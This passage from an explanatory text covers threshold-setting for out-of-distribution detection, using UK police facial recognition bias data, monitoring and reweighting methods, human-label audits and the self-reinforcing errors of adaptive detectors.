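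The evidence is also narrow. The researchers degraded good photos artificially and tested only one demographic group. Their ten matchers shared a design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. In a much larger database, a stranger might have one lookalike so close that all ten matchers choose it.

### Different errors for different groups

British police forces can search about 19 million custody photos on the Police National Database and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that the forces use. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer was absent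 from the database. The next table gives the false acceptance rates for those searches, and its last row gives the share of enrolled people found.

| Group | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
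| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| *Enrolled people found* | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false acceptance rate was about 100 times as high for Black women as for White women. This ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and 82 White women, and the rate for White women was close to zero. At 0.70, the ratio was about five, but the difference between the two rates had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce the ratio between groups while producing far more false matches for all of them.

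A high threshold causes unequal false rejections instead. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false acceptances, but it wrongly rejected 2% of enrolled Asian people, 9% of White people and 13% of Black people, including 17% of Black men.

Separate thresholds could make the false acceptance rates more similar. In this test, thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for White men would give rates of 1.2% and 1.6%. But an operator would have to judge the person's race and sex from the search photo, which may be a poor-quality image from a security camera.

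The overall rate also depends on who appears in the search photos. Using the same software and a threshold of 0.70 throughout, the laboratory estimated that 34% of searches for absent people would return a match if all six groups were equally common, 15% if the groups appeared in their national proportions, and 13% if they appeared in the proportions found among people arrested.

These rates probably do not describe ordinary police searches. The test photos were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with about 5 in the 14×14 photos of Pangelinan and colleagues. The laboratory warns that photo quality can shift the scores and may require retuning. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database. If comparisons were independent, a false acceptance rate of 0.2% would grow to about 19%. The true increase would depend on who is in the larger database,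 but the zeros in the table do not show that false acceptances would be rare in a database of 19 million photos.

### A higher threshold, briefly

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

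In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". This is a legitimate concern, because a search tool that misses suspects harms victims of crime. But the size of that harm can't be worked out from the two percentages. Out of every 100 searches, 42 no longer returned a potential match. The higher threshold lost nothing of value if all 42 had returned only innocent people, but it lost three quarters of the useful results if all 42 had included the right person. The police could have found out by following up a sample of the lost matches.

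Photo quality could explain part of the fall. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 still found 91.9% of enrolled people, down from 99.8%. The same change could lose many more true matches with blurred images from security cameras, as the fixed threshold did in the study by Pangelinan and colleagues.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where one existed. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was probably no higher than about 0.80. At 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match, as did 9.9% of such searches for Black women.

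The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police treat it as intelligence that needs other supporting evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the biases. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the laboratory's results came out, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

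A lenient threshold with careful human review can be a reasonable design, but the review then becomes part of the rejection rule and needs testing too. The laboratory's test explicitly excluded the review. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the review works, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

Inspectors examined the review process in 2026 at the Home Office's request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of their November report. Some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the software. Users had also searched with blurred photos or photos showing several faces. The police lead on facial recognition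 said forces remained committed to responsible use. These findings weaken the case for relying on human review to make up for a lenient threshold.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. In August 2026, the ICO urged forces to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). On November 4, the Home Office announced plans for new laws and an independent watchdog (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Later that month, the inspectors still found no comprehensive law governing facial recognition (Bot Mutiny). Police can lower match thresholds without judicial oversight (Biometric Update, *UK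 regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*).

The Home Office has also chosen replacement software from IDEMIA for a new national service. It says independent tests found settings with no significant differences between groups. The new software will need its own threshold.

### Monitoring the rejection rate

The easiest check on a deployed rule is to count how often it rejects, which needs no labels. A sudden change is a good reason to look at some images, but the count alone cannot show what has changed or which way to move the threshold.

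In the normal model with a prevalence of 1%, a threshold of 1.64 rejects 5.6% of all inputs. If this rises to 10%, the prevalence may have risen to 8.5%, or the scores of known inputs may have gone up by a third of a standard deviation. Raising the threshold until the rule again rejects 5.6% of inputs roughly restores the old false rejection rate if the scores went up, but it raises the false acceptance rate from 36% to 54% if the prevalence rose.

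The rejection count can also miss serious changes. If unknown inputs began to score exactly like known ones, the false acceptance rate would rise from 36% to 95%, but the share of inputs rejected would fall only from 5.6% to 5.1%.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* calculates how much this ambiguity limits the detection of unknowns. Suppose a rule may reject at most 10% of known inputs, and 5% of inputs are unknowns that score just like the most unusual tenth of known ones. The high-scoring region then holds 14.5% of all inputs, made up of the 5% that are unknown and a tenth of the other 95%. Without labels, this looks the same as if every input were known and the known scores had drifted upwards. The rule must stay within its 10% limit in that case too, so it may reject only 10 of the 14.5 percentage points and catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unknowns.

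The paper also gives a way to reset the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false rejection rate and $\pi_{\max}$ an upper limit on prevalence. The method rejects no more than a share $\alpha(1-\pi_{\max})$ of all inputs. Even if every rejected input is known,

$$\text{FR} \le \frac{\alpha\,(1-\pi_{\max})}{1-\pi} \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\pi_{\max} = 10\%$, the method rejects at most 9% of inputs. In practice it rejects somewhat fewer, to allow for sampling error. The guarantee holds only if the prevalence of unknowns does not exceed $\pi_{\max}$ and recent inputs are representative of the next ones. When unknowns are common, the method misses many of them. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a prevalence of 20%, it rejects at most 4% of inputs, so it accepts at least 80% of the unknowns.

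In the paper's experiments, thresholds set on training-time examples to reject 10% of known inputs rejected 19.4% on average. A version of the method that estimates the prevalence limit from the data reduced this to 4.2% where drift was substantial. This version caught a median of 67% of the unknowns that an oracle threshold would have caught. The estimate is safe only if drift makes enough known inputs look unusual to outweigh the unknowns that look familiar, and checking this requires labels.

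### Reweighting the calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds only if known inputs in use resemble the calibration examples. When conditions become more or less common but the scores under each condition stay the same, weights can restore the match. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as common inputs like $x$ are among known inputs in use as in the calibration set. The weighted p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

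and the rule again rejects $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a plankton laboratory has 900 clear and 100 cloudy calibration images, and its threshold rejects 2% of the clear ones and 32% of the cloudy ones. As with the copepods and bristle worms earlier, the overall rejection rate is 5% but would rise to 17% if the two groups became equally common. To correct for this, the laboratory can weight each cloudy image by 5 and each clear one by 5/9, so that the two groups count equally. Recomputing the threshold with these weights brings the rate back to about 5%. The new threshold is less precise, because the weighted set is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted images.

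The method assumes that the weights are accurate and that every condition in use also occurs in the calibration set. It could not have corrected the threshold for a face matcher whose calibration set contained no low-resolution photos. Weights estimated from unlabelled inputs can also be wrong. If most of the cloudy images show unknown organisms, the laboratory will overestimate how many known images are cloudy and set too lenient a threshold. Even with accurate weights, the method controls only false rejections.

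### Checking accepted inputs

To measure false acceptance, someone has to check inputs that the rule accepted. Checking only rejected inputs reveals needless rejections but misses bubbles already recorded as copepods. The checker should choose the accepted inputs at random, because checking only suspicious-looking ones would miss unknowns that resemble known classes.

Small audits provide little information when unknowns are rare. In the normal model at a prevalence of 1%, a random audit of 500 accepted inputs finds about two unknowns on average, and about 15% of such audits find none. Estimating the false acceptance rate also requires the number of unknowns among the rejected inputs.

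Audits of accepted inputs cannot show how many inputs a system wrongly rejected. Live facial recognition is an example. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts and 0.0003% of the faces scanned. But these figures do not include the number of wanted people who walked past without causing an alert. To estimate that number, police could add volunteers to the watchlist and send them past the cameras. Similar tests would help with database searches, where an expert often cannot tell whether the person in a photo is enrolled.

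### Updating the threshold with expert labels

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, turn such audits into a method for setting the threshold. (Their "false positive rate" is the false acceptance rate.) They have in mind systems such as medical scanners, where an expert examines every rejected input anyway. The method works as follows:

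1. At first, reject every input and have an expert label it as known or unknown.
2. Use the labels to estimate the false acceptance rate at each possible threshold, and add a margin for uncertainty.
3. Choose the most lenient threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit.
4. From then on, have the expert label every rejected input and a random share $p$ of the accepted ones, and keep updating the threshold.

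Each unknown found among the accepted inputs counts as $1/p$ unknowns. If the expert labels a fifth of accepted inputs ($p = 1/5$) and finds one unknown there and 95 among the rejected inputs, the estimated false acceptance rate is about 5 in 100. The margin has to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval because the method checks the estimate after every input, and because earlier thresholds affect which inputs get labels.

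In simulations with a 5% limit, the method needed 1,770 inputs to find its first usable threshold when 20% were unknown, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 unknowns, the number needed to shrink the margin to five percentage points. If 1% of inputs were unknown, an expert would therefore have to label about 35,000 inputs before the system could accept any by itself.

The thresholds stayed within the limit both in simulations and on real images. Vishwakarma and colleagues used a narrower margin in these experiments than in their proof, because the theoretical margin was too pessimistic. The results support the narrower margin, but the formal guarantee does not cover it.

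That guarantee also assumes that the data stay the same over time. Changes in prevalence or in the known inputs do not affect the false acceptance rate at a given threshold, but a new kind of unknown does. The method can adapt by using only the most recent labelled unknowns. With a short window, it detects a change sooner, but the margin stays wide, so the threshold is stricter than necessary. Once the system detects a change, it can start again by rejecting everything, but until then the false acceptance rate may exceed the limit.

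*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by updating the score along with the threshold. It assumes the expert labels are correct and leaves changes in image quality to future work.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Labels are expensive, so some systems update themselves using their own decisions. *PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that create new classes during use and must assign each input to a known class, a class already discovered or a new one. According to the paper, early mistakes are hard to correct and tend to spread, splitting known classes and creating false new ones. Its method sets the starting thresholds by simulating discovery with known classes, then adjusts them using well-established new classes. This assumes that the simulation resembles real discovery and that the established classes are genuine.

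*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* analyses how mistakes spread in a simpler system. The detector keeps a bank of presumed unknown inputs and rates a new input as more unusual if it resembles them. After each batch, it adds the most unusual inputs to the bank, even if the batch contains only known inputs. It then rates similar known inputs as more unusual, so it is more likely to add them next time.

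Let $\rho$ be the share of the bank that is wrong, and suppose that a share $a + b\rho$ of new additions is wrong. The bank settles where the two shares are equal:

$$\rho = a + b\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$, a tenth of the bank ends up wrong. In the experiments, $a$ was about 0.05 and $b$ about 0.945, so the predicted share is 91%. The measured share was above 90% when unknowns were rare and arrived in bursts. In those conditions, with at most 10% of inputs unknown, the AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than for the same detector without updates. A repeat with new random draws gave a loss of 0.114. According to the paper, $b$ was so high partly because the detectors add a fixed fraction of every batch.

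The damage was worst at the lowest prevalence tested, 1%, because most batches contained no unknowns to add. The corrupted detector also rejected very little, so someone monitoring only false rejections might have thought it was working well.

The paper compares each candidate for the bank with a fixed set of known examples, not with the bank itself, so earlier mistakes cannot make later ones more likely. In the main experiments, wrong additions never exceeded 11.1% of the bank. The guarantee requires known inputs in use to resemble the fixed set, so drift can weaken it.

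Even the protected bank did not improve detection. The detector caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer unknowns when it used half of its allowed false rejections for decisions based on the bank than when it used the original score alone. A builder with similar data would do better to leave the score unchanged and instead label recent inputs and check the threshold.
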